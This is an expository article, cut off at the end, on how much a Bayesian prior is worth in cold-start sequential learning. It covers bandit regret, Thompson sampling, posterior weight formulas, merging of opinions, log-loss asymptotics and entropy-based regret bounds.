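# Cold starts in sequential learning: how the value of a prior changes as observations accumulate

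## What is a cold start, and what does it mean for a prior to be worth something?

A cold start occurs when a learner must make decisions before it has data about the case in front of it. The learner may be a website choosing which advertisement to show or a recommender system choosing items for a user. It often has information from elsewhere, such as what earlier users liked. Bayesian statistics expresses this information as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any observation. People commonly believe that a prior matters most over a short run of decisions and less as data accumulate. Whether that is true depends on what "matters" means, and making that precise requires definitions from the theory of sequential decisions.

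Zhao and Frazier (2014), in *A Markov Decision Process Analysis of the Cold Start Problem in Bayesian Information Filtering*, describe a typical case from building a recommender for arXiv.org, an online repository of scientific articles where popular subject areas such as astrophysics received roughly 80 new articles a week. For a long-standing user, the system can train a classifier on past feedback and forward only the articles it predicts to be relevant. A new user has given no feedback, so the system can learn which categories interest them only by forwarding articles and seeing the response, with a penalty for each irrelevant article. Forwarding an article that will probably disappoint can still be worthwhile, because the response improves later choices. How much of this exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the user stays, which nobody knows in advance, so Zhao and Frazier treat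 the user's lifetime as random. For each category, they estimate a prior from long-time users' feedback on older articles. They also explain that short runs need separate attention because much of the theory describes how losses grow with time and ignores constant factors, which are just as important in small samples.

The phrase "cold start" is older than recommender systems and ordinarily means starting an engine below its operating temperature. Computer engineers were using it by the 1970s. In *Cold-start vs. warm-start miss ratios*, Easton and Fagin (1978) applied it to measurements that begin with a computer's first-level memory store empty, so that early requests for data miss. For large stores, these initial misses could noticeably affect the measured miss ratio even over long runs. By 1997 builders of recommenders were using the phrase too. In *SOaP*, a paper on a system for sharing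 web bookmarks, Guo, Kreifelts and Voss called cold start a "well-known problem", since a recommender needs a large set of ratings to make good recommendations. Their system began with bookmark pages that people had already published. This is a warm start, in which a learner starts from earlier, simulated or predicted data instead of from nothing. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) applied the term "cold start" to films that no one had yet rated, and used the cast list to guess who would like them. They noted that new users pose much the same problem as new items.

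### Bandits and regret

The standard model of learning by repeated choice is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). The learner is a gambler facing a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, and the learner can find out about an arm only by pulling it. The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions the learner will make. In the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, arm $k$ pays 1 with probability $\theta_k$ and 0 otherwise, so $\theta_k$ is also the arm's mean reward. For a website, the arms could be banner advertisements, with a click counting as a payout of 1.

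The gap of an arm is the difference between the mean reward of the best arm and its own. Regret is the expected reward lost over the horizon by not always choosing the best arm. If the learner chooses arm $A_t$ at decision $t$, its regret on a problem $\theta$ is

$$R(T;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\max_k \theta_k - \theta_{A_t}\right)\right].$$

If three arms have means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two inferior arms have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2. A learner that always chose at random would lose 0.1 per decision on average, or 100 over a thousand decisions.

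This quantity is defined for one fixed problem. Bayesian regret is its average over problems drawn from a stated distribution $p$, which Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, write as the sum of $R(T;\theta)\,p(\theta)$ over all possible problems. The two can change differently over time. Russo and colleagues simulated the three arms above, and also bandits whose three means were drawn from a uniform distribution. Regret per decision was generally smaller on the fixed problem early on, because confusing arms with similar means adds little regret, but it was larger later because such arms take longer to tell apart.

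### From a prior to a decision

The convenient prior for a Bernoulli arm is the beta distribution, Beta($\alpha,\beta$), whose density at $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) is uniform, so every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. With a beta prior, applying Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new data, only requires counting. Each success adds one to $\alpha$, each failure adds one to $\beta$, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. The parameters therefore act like counts of past successes and failures. Their sum is the prior strength, $n_0$, the number of observations the prior counts as in the updating formula.

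Beta(8,2), for example, has strength 10 and mean 0.8. One failure turns it into Beta(8,3) and lowers the mean to about 0.73. The same failure lowers the mean of a uniform prior from 0.5 to about 0.33. Further observations reduce the prior's weight in the estimate at a rate that depends on the prior's strength.

Besides a posterior, a learner needs a rule for choosing an arm. Russo and colleagues show that a greedy rule, which takes the arm with the highest posterior mean, can settle on an inferior arm. Suppose a greedy learner with uniform priors tries the 0.7 arm first and gets two successes. Its estimate for the other arms is still 0.5, so it keeps choosing the 0.7 arm, and further successes only confirm the choice. In ten thousand simulations of a thousand decisions each, the greedy rule did not always converge on the best arm.

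Thompson sampling avoids this trap by choosing at random in proportion to what is still plausible. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for two-armed problems in clinical trials. For Bernoulli arms it runs as follows:

1. For each arm, draw one value at random from the arm's current posterior.
2. Choose the arm with the largest drawn value.
3. Observe the reward, update that arm's posterior, and return to the first step.

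Together, the draws describe one possible world, and the rule picks the best arm in that world. An arm's chance of selection therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best arm. Russo and colleagues give an example with uniform priors in which the first arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It effectively stops choosing the second arm, which has a long record of mediocre results, but continues to test the third because that arm has been tried only five times.

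An upper-confidence rule explores without randomness, by choosing the arm with the highest plausible mean:

1. For each arm, compute an estimate of its mean reward and a width that reflects the remaining uncertainty.
2. Choose the arm for which estimate plus width is largest.
3. Observe the reward, recompute, and return to the first step.

The estimate and the width can come from a posterior or from the observed rewards alone. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, compare one rule of each type on arms with normally distributed rewards. In BayesUCB, which uses a prior, an arm's width after $N$ observations is

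$$\sqrt{2 s^2 \log(1/\delta)}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single reward, and $\delta$ a small error probability that the designer sets. Letting $\sigma_0$ go to infinity removes the prior. If the learner also begins by trying every arm once, the result is UCB1, the standard rule without a prior. Since the two rules otherwise match, any difference in their regret comes down to the prior.

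### Two roles of a prior

A prior can describe how problems arise. For example, a company's new users come from a population whose tastes follow some distribution, whether or not any learner knows it. Bayesian regret is an average over this distribution. A prior can also be information that one learner has and another lacks. Atsidakou and colleagues similarly distinguish the value of the prior "in the objective" from its value "as a side information given to the learner". For cold starts, only the value of the prior as information matters, and it is measured by comparing a learner that has the prior with one that lacks it on the same problems.

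Confusing the prior's two roles leads to mistakes, because changing the distribution changes both the problems and what the learner knows about them. The leading term of Atsidakou and colleagues' bound on Bayesian regret goes to zero both as the prior becomes very narrow and as it becomes very wide. With a narrow prior, the learner has little left to find out. A wide prior gives the learner almost no information about any arm, but bandits drawn from it tend to have large gaps between arms, which are easy to detect. UCB1 also benefits from those gaps, although it uses no prior. A drop in Bayesian regret after a change of prior therefore does not prove that the prior's information was worth more.

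Liu and Li mention the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on a single problem. Bayesian regret is then zero because the learner already knows the best arm. A learner without that knowledge would still incur regret while finding the best arm, and that regret would be the value of the prior. They add that Bayesian regret is defined under the assumption that the prior is correct. A misspecified prior, one that differs from the distribution that problems actually come from, can have a negative value.

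The right experiment holds the problems fixed and varies only the information the learner has. Atsidakou and colleagues ran one with ten arms and a horizon of 1,000, averaging over 10,000 runs. They drew the arms' means from a distribution that BayesUCB used as its prior and UCB1 did not use. BayesUCB had lower regret, and still did when the researchers varied the number of arms, the noise and the prior.

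### The value of a prior and its three readings

The value of a prior, $V(T)$, is regret without the prior minus regret with it, on the same problems over the same horizon:

$$V(T) = R_{\text{without}}(T) - R_{\text{with}}(T).$$

It is a property of a prior together with a set of problems and a pair of decision rules, since a clumsy rule can waste good information. Even with all of these fixed, people who talk about a prior's value over time may have any of three quantities in mind:

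- The total saving is $V(T)$ itself, all the reward that the prior has rescued up to decision $T$.
- The relative saving is $V(T)/R_{\text{without}}(T)$, the share of the uninformed learner's regret that the prior removes.
- The marginal saving is $V(T) - V(T-1)$, the extra amount saved by the latest decision. (This assumes rules that do not depend on the horizon. If a learner tunes its rule to $T$, a longer horizon changes its earlier choices as well.)

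An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an uninformed learner loses $1/t$ at its $t$-th decision, and the prior is worth a head start of nine decisions, so the informed learner loses $1/(t+9)$.

| Decisions, T | Regret without prior | Regret with prior | Total saving | Relative saving | Marginal saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.72 | 2.21 | 75% | 0.047 |
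| 100 | 5.19 | 2.44 | 2.74 | 53% | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 4.67 | 2.82 | 38% | 0.000009 |

The total saving rises towards a ceiling of about 2.83, which is what the uninformed learner loses in its first nine decisions, which the informed learner skips. The relative saving shrinks slowly, because regret keeps growing after the total saving has nearly stopped growing, and the marginal saving collapses almost immediately. The claim that the prior's value shrinks with the horizon is therefore true here of the relative and marginal savings but false of the total. Actual bandits need not follow this pattern, but when they do, two people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether a prior fades, because they are measuring its value differently.

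The right quantity depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to pay for a survey of its future users should compare the price with the total saving over the time it expects to serve them. Engineers who want to know whether a system that has run for a year still benefits from its original prior should look at the marginal saving.

### A horizon of one decision

At $T = 1$ the three readings carry the same information. Suppose two Bernoulli arms have success rates drawn from Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8), with means of 0.8 and 0.2. A learner that knows these priors chooses the first arm and earns 0.8 in expectation. A learner that knows nothing chooses at random and earns the average, 0.5, so $V(1) = 0.3$. The first arm is the worse one in only about 0.17% of problems, so the informed learner's regret is about 0.0001, against 0.3001 for the random choice. A learner using Thompson sampling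 with the same priors would pick the second arm with the same 0.17% probability and earn 0.799, so it gains slightly less from the same information.

Now suppose both arms have the prior Beta(8,2). Either choice earns 0.8 in expectation, with or without the prior, so $V(1) = 0$. $V(1)$ is still 0 if the prior is a hundred times stronger, with Beta(800,200) on both arms. Before any data arrive, a prior can improve the expected reward only if it gives one arm a higher mean than another, and here the means are equal.

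Knowing the general level of the arms can still help later. Compare two greedy learners, one with Beta(8,2) on both arms and one with uniform priors. Each keeps its first arm after a success and switches after a failure, so they act alike for two decisions and $V(2)$ is also zero. They can first differ at the third decision, if the first arm has given a success and then a failure. The informed learner now estimates that arm's success rate at 9/12, or 0.75, and switches because it expects 0.8 from the untried arm. The uninformed learner estimates both arms at 0.5 and picks one at random. Switching has an expected reward of 0.8, and picking at random has 0.775. This history has a probability of about 0.145, and the two learners do equally well after every other history, so $V(3)$ is about 0.004. The gain is tiny, but all three readings have risen from zero, so a prior that treats the arms alike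 is worth least at the shortest horizon.

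## How fast do observations outweigh a prior when the learner does not choose them?

In a bandit, a prior affects both how the learner interprets each reward and which rewards it sees, because the learner's estimates determine which arm it tries next. The first effect is easier to study alone, in a learner that does not choose its observations, such as one estimating an advertisement's click rate from a log of past visits. The data are then the same whatever the learner believes, and simple algebra gives the prior's influence exactly.

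### The weight formula

Suppose the click rate $\theta$ has the prior Beta($\alpha,\beta$), and $n$ independent visits include $k$ clicks. For a given $\theta$, the probability of that sequence is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, so the posterior density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\cdot\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k} = \theta^{\alpha+k-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+n-k-1},$$

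which is the form of a Beta($\alpha+k,\ \beta+n-k$) density. Write $n_0=\alpha+\beta$ for the prior strength and $\mu_0=\alpha/n_0$ for the prior mean. The posterior mean is then

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{n_0+n} = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, and the prior's weight is $n_0/(n_0+n)$.

Normally distributed observations lead to the same formula. Let each observation have mean $\theta$ and known variance $\sigma^2$, and let the prior for $\theta$ be normal with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data adds their exponents. Both exponents are quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is normal too. Completing the square shows that its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, is $1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2$. Its mean averages $\mu_0$ and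 the sample mean $\bar{x}$ in proportion to those two terms. Setting $n_0=\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ gives

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{n_0\mu_0+n\bar{x}}{n_0+n}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_0+n}.$$

A prior whose standard deviation is half that of the noise therefore counts as four observations.

A prior of strength 10 has 50% of the weight after 10 observations, 10% after 90 and 1% after 990. A prior of strength 100 needs ten times as many observations to fall to the same weights. How far the prior moves the estimate also depends on how far its mean is from the observed frequency. A Beta(8,2) prior has mean 0.8 and strength 10. If 36 of 90 visits produce a click, it raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.44. If 72 do, the observed frequency is also 0.8, so the prior doesn't change the estimate, although it still has 10% of the weight.

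### Savings in squared error

Now suppose that the prior is correct, meaning that $\theta$ really comes from the normal distribution the learner uses. The expected squared error of the posterior mean is then the posterior variance, $\sigma^2/(n+n_0)$. A learner without the prior can use the sample mean, whose expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$. The prior is thus equivalent to a head start of $n_0$ observations, and it saves

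$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n+n_0} = \frac{\sigma^2 n_0}{n(n+n_0)}.$$

Once $n$ is much larger than $n_0$, the saving is close to $\sigma^2 n_0/n^2$, so ten times as many observations make it about a hundred times smaller. The saving as a fraction of the sample mean's error is $n_0/(n+n_0)$, which is the prior's weight. These formulas also hold for a correct beta prior if $\sigma^2$ stands for the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ over the prior, which is about 0.145 for Beta(8,2).

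If the learner reports an estimate after every observation, its savings accumulate. For a whole number $n_0$, the total over the first $N$ estimates is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{n+n_0}\right) = \sigma^2\left(H_N+H_{n_0}-H_{N+n_0}\right),$$

where $H_m = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$ is the $m$-th harmonic number. As $N$ grows, every term after the first $n_0$ eventually cancels, so the total approaches $\sigma^2 H_{n_0}$. This is what the uninformed learner pays for its first $n_0$ estimates. The invented example in the previous section, with losses of $1/t$ and $1/(t+9)$, was a sum of this kind.

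A prior of strength 10 reduces expected squared error by a total of $2.93\,\sigma^2$, summed over all observations. About 77% of that reduction comes in the first 10 observations and 97% in the first 100.

| Observations | Prior's weight | Saving on this estimate, in units of σ² | Total saving so far, in units of σ² | Share of lifetime saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 31% |
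| 10 | 50% | 0.050 | 2.26 | 77% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.00091 | 2.83 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.0000099 | 2.92 | 99.7% |

The uninformed learner's total error keeps growing, so the share of it that the prior prevents falls from 91% after one observation to 39% after a thousand.

The benefit of a correct prior grows only roughly logarithmically with its strength, since $H_{n_0}$ is roughly $\ln n_0 + 0.58$. A correct prior of strength 100 reduces expected squared error, summed over all sample sizes, by $5.19\,\sigma^2$, only about 1.8 times as much as one of strength 10. With bandits, changing the prior also changed how hard the problems were for UCB1. That does not happen in the normal case, because the sample mean has expected squared error $\sigma^2/n$ whatever the value of $\theta$, so changing the prior's strength affects only the informed learner.

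These sums leave out any estimate made before the first observation, when there is no sample mean. An uninformed learner must then guess some value $g$, and using the prior mean $\mu_0$ instead reduces the squared error by $(g-\mu_0)^2$ on average. If the guess is two noise standard deviations from the prior mean, the reduction is $4\,\sigma^2$, more than a prior of strength 10 provides over all later estimates combined.

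### Beyond convenient priors

Few real priors are exactly beta or normal. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the prior's influence on the posterior fades for a much larger class. *Bayes Procedures*, a chapter of van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998), proves it under these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one member of a family of distributions with finitely many parameters, and the true parameter $\theta_0$ is not on the edge of its permitted range.
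- The distribution varies smoothly with the parameter near $\theta_0$, and the Fisher information there is not degenerate. Fisher information, $I(\theta)$, measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. For a Bernoulli rate it is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$.
- With enough data, statistical tests can reliably separate $\theta_0$ from all values more than any fixed distance away.
- The prior has a density near $\theta_0$ that is continuous and positive at $\theta_0$.

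Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, typically the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance $1/(nI(\theta_0))$. Neither the centre nor the variance depends on the prior. The total variation distance between the posterior and this normal distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, goes to zero in probability.

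The proof first shows that nearly all of the posterior lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from $\theta_0$. A continuous prior density is almost constant over such a small region, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. *Asymptotic normality of the posterior in relative entropy* (Clarke, 1999) shows that the convergence also holds in relative entropy when the data are independent and the prior is smooth. Relative entropy is the average log ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to an outcome, with the average taken under the first distribution.

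Two people's posterior means can converge faster than their full posterior distributions. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, a sceptic and an optimist watch the same coin. The sceptic starts with a Beta(1,8) prior and expects 11% heads, while the optimist starts with Beta(8,1) and expects 89%. Both priors have strength 9, so after $n$ flips the posterior means differ by exactly $7/(n+9)$, regardless of the results. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the average total variation distance between the posteriors falls much more slowly, at about $5.85/\sqrt{n}$.

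| Flips | Difference between posterior means | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

The second measure falls more slowly because the posteriors also become narrower. Their means approach each other at a rate of $1/n$ while their widths shrink at $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference relative to the width falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. After a thousand flips, the sceptic and the optimist differ by less than one percentage point on the probability that the next flip is heads, but they may still differ by about 18 points on the probability that the coin's bias exceeds some value close to 0.65. The same data can therefore make a prior almost irrelevant to a forecast while leaving it important to a judgement about whether the parameter exceeds a particular value.

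### The merging of opinions

Unlike Bernstein–von Mises, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 requires neither independent observations nor a family with finitely many parameters. It concerns two people with different probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over everything they might ever observe. It assumes that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. If both people update on the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events goes to zero, with probability one under $Q$.

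The proof in QuantEcon's lecture uses the ratio $Z_n$ of the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assign to the first $n$ observations. Under $P$, this ratio is a martingale, meaning its expected next value is always its current value, and it converges to a limit. Under $Q$, the limit is positive with probability one. Once the ratio has settled near this limit, new observations barely change it, so both people must give those observations nearly the same probabilities.

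Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. They also show that it is not always sufficient if probabilities need only add up over finitely many events, as in Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement about a coin with one specific bias, such as 0.65. The sceptic and the optimist rule out the same events, so the theorem applies to almost every sequence when the coin's bias is drawn from either prior. But a continuous prior gives zero probability to any single bias. Agreement about a coin with a bias of exactly 0.65 follows instead from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

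Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate either, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. The average total variation distance was still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000. The five slowest coins all had biases below 0.004. The optimist's prior density at a bias $p$ is $8p^7$, which is nearly zero there, so the optimist needs a lot of evidence to accept such a small bias. If forecasts are scored by log loss, the density a prior gives to the truth also determines the total loss from using that prior.

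### The lifetime difference in log loss

Log loss scores probability forecasts by charging a forecaster $-\ln q$ when it gave probability $q$ to what happened. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Successive conditional probabilities multiply, so a forecaster's total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The difference between two forecasters' total losses is therefore the logarithm of the ratio $Z_n$ from the merging theorem.

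In data compression, a Bayesian forecaster's total expected excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true distribution is, to within two bits, the extra length of a file compressed with the Bayesian forecasts (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014, *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*).

This excess loss grows only logarithmically, as Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, proved. For independent observations from a smooth family with $d$ parameters, and a prior density $w$ that is continuous and positive at the true $\theta$, Krattenthaler and Slater, in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, give their result as

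$$D_n = \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac12\ln\det I(\theta) - \ln w(\theta) + o(1),$$

where $D_n$ is the expected excess loss after $n$ observations and $o(1)$ is a remainder that goes to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter offer an intuition for these terms. The Bayesian forecaster's probability for the data is an average over all parameter values, weighted by the prior. After $n$ observations, only values within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value still give the data nearly as high a probability as the true value does. In $d$ dimensions, this region has a volume of about $n^{-d/2}$, so its prior probability is about $w(\theta)\,n^{-d/2}$. The negative logarithm of this probability is $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n - \ln w(\theta)$. More informative observations, as measured by the Fisher information, make the region smaller.

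The prior enters the formula only through $-\ln w(\theta)$, which *Horseshoe Priors and MDP* (2026) calls the "self-information of the true parameter". This term does not depend on $n$. Subtracting the formula for one prior from that for another cancels everything else, so the difference in expected total loss converges to the log ratio of their densities at the truth:

$$D_n^{(2)} - D_n^{(1)} \;\longrightarrow\; \ln\frac{w_1(\theta)}{w_2(\theta)}.$$

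Compared with using $w_2$, using $w_1$ thus lowers a forecaster's total loss by a fixed amount if $w_1$ gives the truth more density, and raises it by a fixed amount if $w_1$ gives the truth less.

Beta(8,2) has the density $72\,\theta^7(1-\theta)$. At 0.8 this is 3.02, and at 0.4 it is 0.071. The uniform density is 1 everywhere. Relative to a uniform prior, Beta(8,2) therefore saves $\ln 3.02 \approx 1.1$ nats if the true rate is 0.8, and costs about 2.6 nats if it is 0.4. The exact expected savings after finite numbers of observations approach these limits quickly:

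| Observations | Saving if the true rate is 0.8, in nats | Saving if the true rate is 0.4, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −1.49 |
| 100 | 1.04 | −2.45 |
| Limit | 1.11 | −2.65 |

When used to compress data, a prior of strength 10 centred on the true rate shortens a long file by about 1.6 bits on average, and a short file by less. If the true rate is instead 0.4, using the same prior lengthens the file by at most 3.8 bits.

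Beta(8,2) does better than the uniform prior in the long run whenever the true rate is between about 0.62 and 0.98. If rates are drawn from Beta(8,2), its average lifetime saving is 0.79 nats. Its possible loss relative to the uniform prior has no upper limit, because its density approaches zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1.

Individual sequences show the same pattern. In one of QuantEcon's simulations with the 65% coin, the sceptic had lost 4.07 nats more than the optimist after 600 flips. The log ratio of their prior densities at 0.65 predicts a lifetime difference of 4.33 nats.

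The savings level off because a prior has little effect on any single late forecast. Clarke (2012) shows in *Comment on Article by Sancetta* that, for normal data with a normal prior, the excess loss at step $t$ is $1/(2t)$ plus a smaller term, whatever the prior's mean and variance. Clarke conjectures $d/(2t)$ for smooth families in general. Adding up $1/(2t)$ gives the $\tfrac12\ln n$ in the total, which every learner without knowledge of $\theta$ incurs. Priors affect only the smaller terms, and the differences they make there have a finite sum.

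A learner "without a prior" is harder to define for log loss than for squared error. The observed frequency cannot replace the posterior mean, because after a single success it would give failure a probability of zero, and the next failure would incur infinite loss. The uninformed forecaster therefore needs a prior too, and the uniform one is only a convention. Another common choice is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$. With this prior, the second and third terms of Clarke and Barron's formula have the same sum for every $\theta$, so the excess loss is asymptotically the same at every true rate. Krattenthaler and Slater recount Clarke and Barron's proof that Jeffreys' prior also asymptotically minimises the worst-case excess loss, if the parameter stays within a closed region away from the edges. For a Bernoulli rate, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½,½). Compared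 with it, Beta(8,2) reduces the loss by 1.3 nats at a rate of 0.8 and increases it by 2.2 nats at 0.4, so the choice of baseline noticeably changes the prior's value.

The exact limit also depends on its assumptions. Lattimore and Hutter extend the formula to data that are dependent or whose distribution changes over time, but only as an upper bound, with a constant that is larger by half a nat per parameter. This bound limits the loss due to each prior but does not determine the difference between two priors. The exact limit also requires the number of parameters to stay fixed as data accumulate. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) avoids the usual normal approximation because the approximation error would be difficult to control as the dimension grows.

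Under these assumptions, total and relative savings diverge under log loss, as they do under squared error. At a true rate of 0.8, Clarke and Barron's formula gives an excess loss after 1,000 observations of 2.95 nats with the uniform prior and 1.85 with Beta(8,2). After a million observations, the figures are 6.41 and 5.30. Beta(8,2) saves about 1.1 nats in both cases, which is 37% of the uniform forecaster's excess loss after 1,000 observations but only 17% after a million.

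## How much regret does a correct prior save in a bandit as the horizon grows?

When the learner's actions don't affect which observations it gets, a correct prior is worth a fixed number of extra observations. For bandits, where the learner chooses its own observations, two well-known results appear to conflict but are both correct, because they hold different things fixed as the horizon grows. The first is a regret bound in which the advantage of a good prior grows with the square root of the horizon. The second is that a learner that ignores the prior does as well in the long run, to leading order, as the best learner that uses it.

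### The entropy bound

Any prior over the arms' rewards implies a probability, for each arm, that it is the best one. Write $A^*$ for the best arm. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{K} P(A^*=a)\,\ln P(A^*=a),$$

measures the learner's uncertainty about which of the $K$ arms to choose. It is zero if the learner already knows, and $\ln K$ if all the arms are equally likely to be best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that if the prior is correct and rewards lie in a range of length one, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most

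$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,H\,T}{2}}.$$

The proof compares what the learner loses at each decision with what it finds out. Let $r_t$ be the expected regret of decision $t$, given everything seen so far, and let $I_t$ be the expected reduction in the entropy of $A^*$ from observing the next reward. The information ratio is $\Gamma_t = r_t^2/I_t$, which *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best arm. The argument then takes four steps:

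1. By definition, $r_t = \sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$, so a learner with a small information ratio can lose a lot only when it expects to learn a lot.
2. If $\Gamma_t$ never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the $r_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, T \sum_t I_t}$, in expectation.
3. The expected information gains add up to the total reduction in entropy, which cannot exceed the initial entropy $H$. Regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma H T}$.
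4. For Thompson sampling, $\bar\Gamma = K/2$.

The last step uses the fact that Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. Its expected regret is therefore the sum, over arms, of the probability that the arm is best times the amount its expected reward would rise if the learner found out that it was best. If finding this out would change the expected reward a lot, the arm's rewards must carry a lot of information about whether it is best. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise. A difference in means is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, which gives the factor 1/2. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, over the $K$ arms, gives the factor $K$.

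With ten arms and 1,000 decisions, if every arm is equally likely to be best, $H$ is 2.30 and the bound is about 107. If one arm has a 90% chance of being best and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally, $H$ is 0.54 and the bound is about 52. The difference between the two bounds grows from 55 at 1,000 decisions to 174 at 10,000 and 551 at 100,000, while their ratio stays the same.

The bound also guarantees that average regret per decision falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $KH/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is proportional to the entropy. For an average of 0.1, about 1,151 decisions are enough with equal probabilities and 272 with the informative prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) applies the same reasoning to dosing 5-FU, a chemotherapy drug. A prior from a scientific model reduces the entropy in that problem from 2.08 to 1.31 nats,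 so an uninformed learner may need up to 1.59 times as many mis-dosed treatment cycles to reach the same regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bounds that depended on the prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* gives one proportional to $\sqrt{KHT/\ln K}$, which matches the upper bound except for a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. A better proof therefore couldn't remove the entropy from the upper bound, at least for the hardest problems.

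Knowledge about how the arms are related lowers the bound by reducing the information ratio instead. If each arm's mean is a linear function of $d$ known features, Russo and Van Roy can replace $K$ with $d$, because a reward from one arm then carries information about others. If the learner sees the reward every arm would have given, the factor $K$ disappears. In that case, with ten arms and 1,000 decisions, the two bounds become 34 and 16.5.

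Entropy omits much of the information in a prior. With the same prior on every arm, all arms are equally likely to be best, so $H = \ln K$ whether that prior is uniform, Beta(8,2) or Beta(800,200). The bound is therefore the same for all three, although the stronger priors give much more information about each arm's success rate.

### Lai's result for a fixed prior

The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is pessimistic for most individual problems, because the regret of a good rule on a fixed problem grows only as $\log T$. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, restates the lower bound that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985. By this bound, any rule that does reasonably well on every problem must choose an inferior arm about $\log T/D$ times, where $D$ is the relative entropy between one reward from that arm and one from the best arm. For normal rewards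 with variance $\sigma^2$ and a gap of $\Delta$, $D$ is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Each of those choices adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the regret from that arm is about $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta$.

Bayesian regret averages this regret over the gaps that the prior generates. A smooth prior gives a positive density to gaps near zero, where $1/\Delta$ becomes very large. But gaps much smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$ add little to the average, because the arms are so similar that choosing the worse one for the whole horizon loses little reward. The average therefore involves the integral of $1/\Delta$ from about $1/\sqrt{T}$ upwards, which is about $\tfrac12\log T$. Multiplying this by the $\log T$ factor in each problem's regret gives a rate of $\log^2 T$.

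Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that this is the best achievable rate. In Kaufmann's slightly more general version, for independent arms whose priors have positive densities, the Bayesian regret of any rule satisfies

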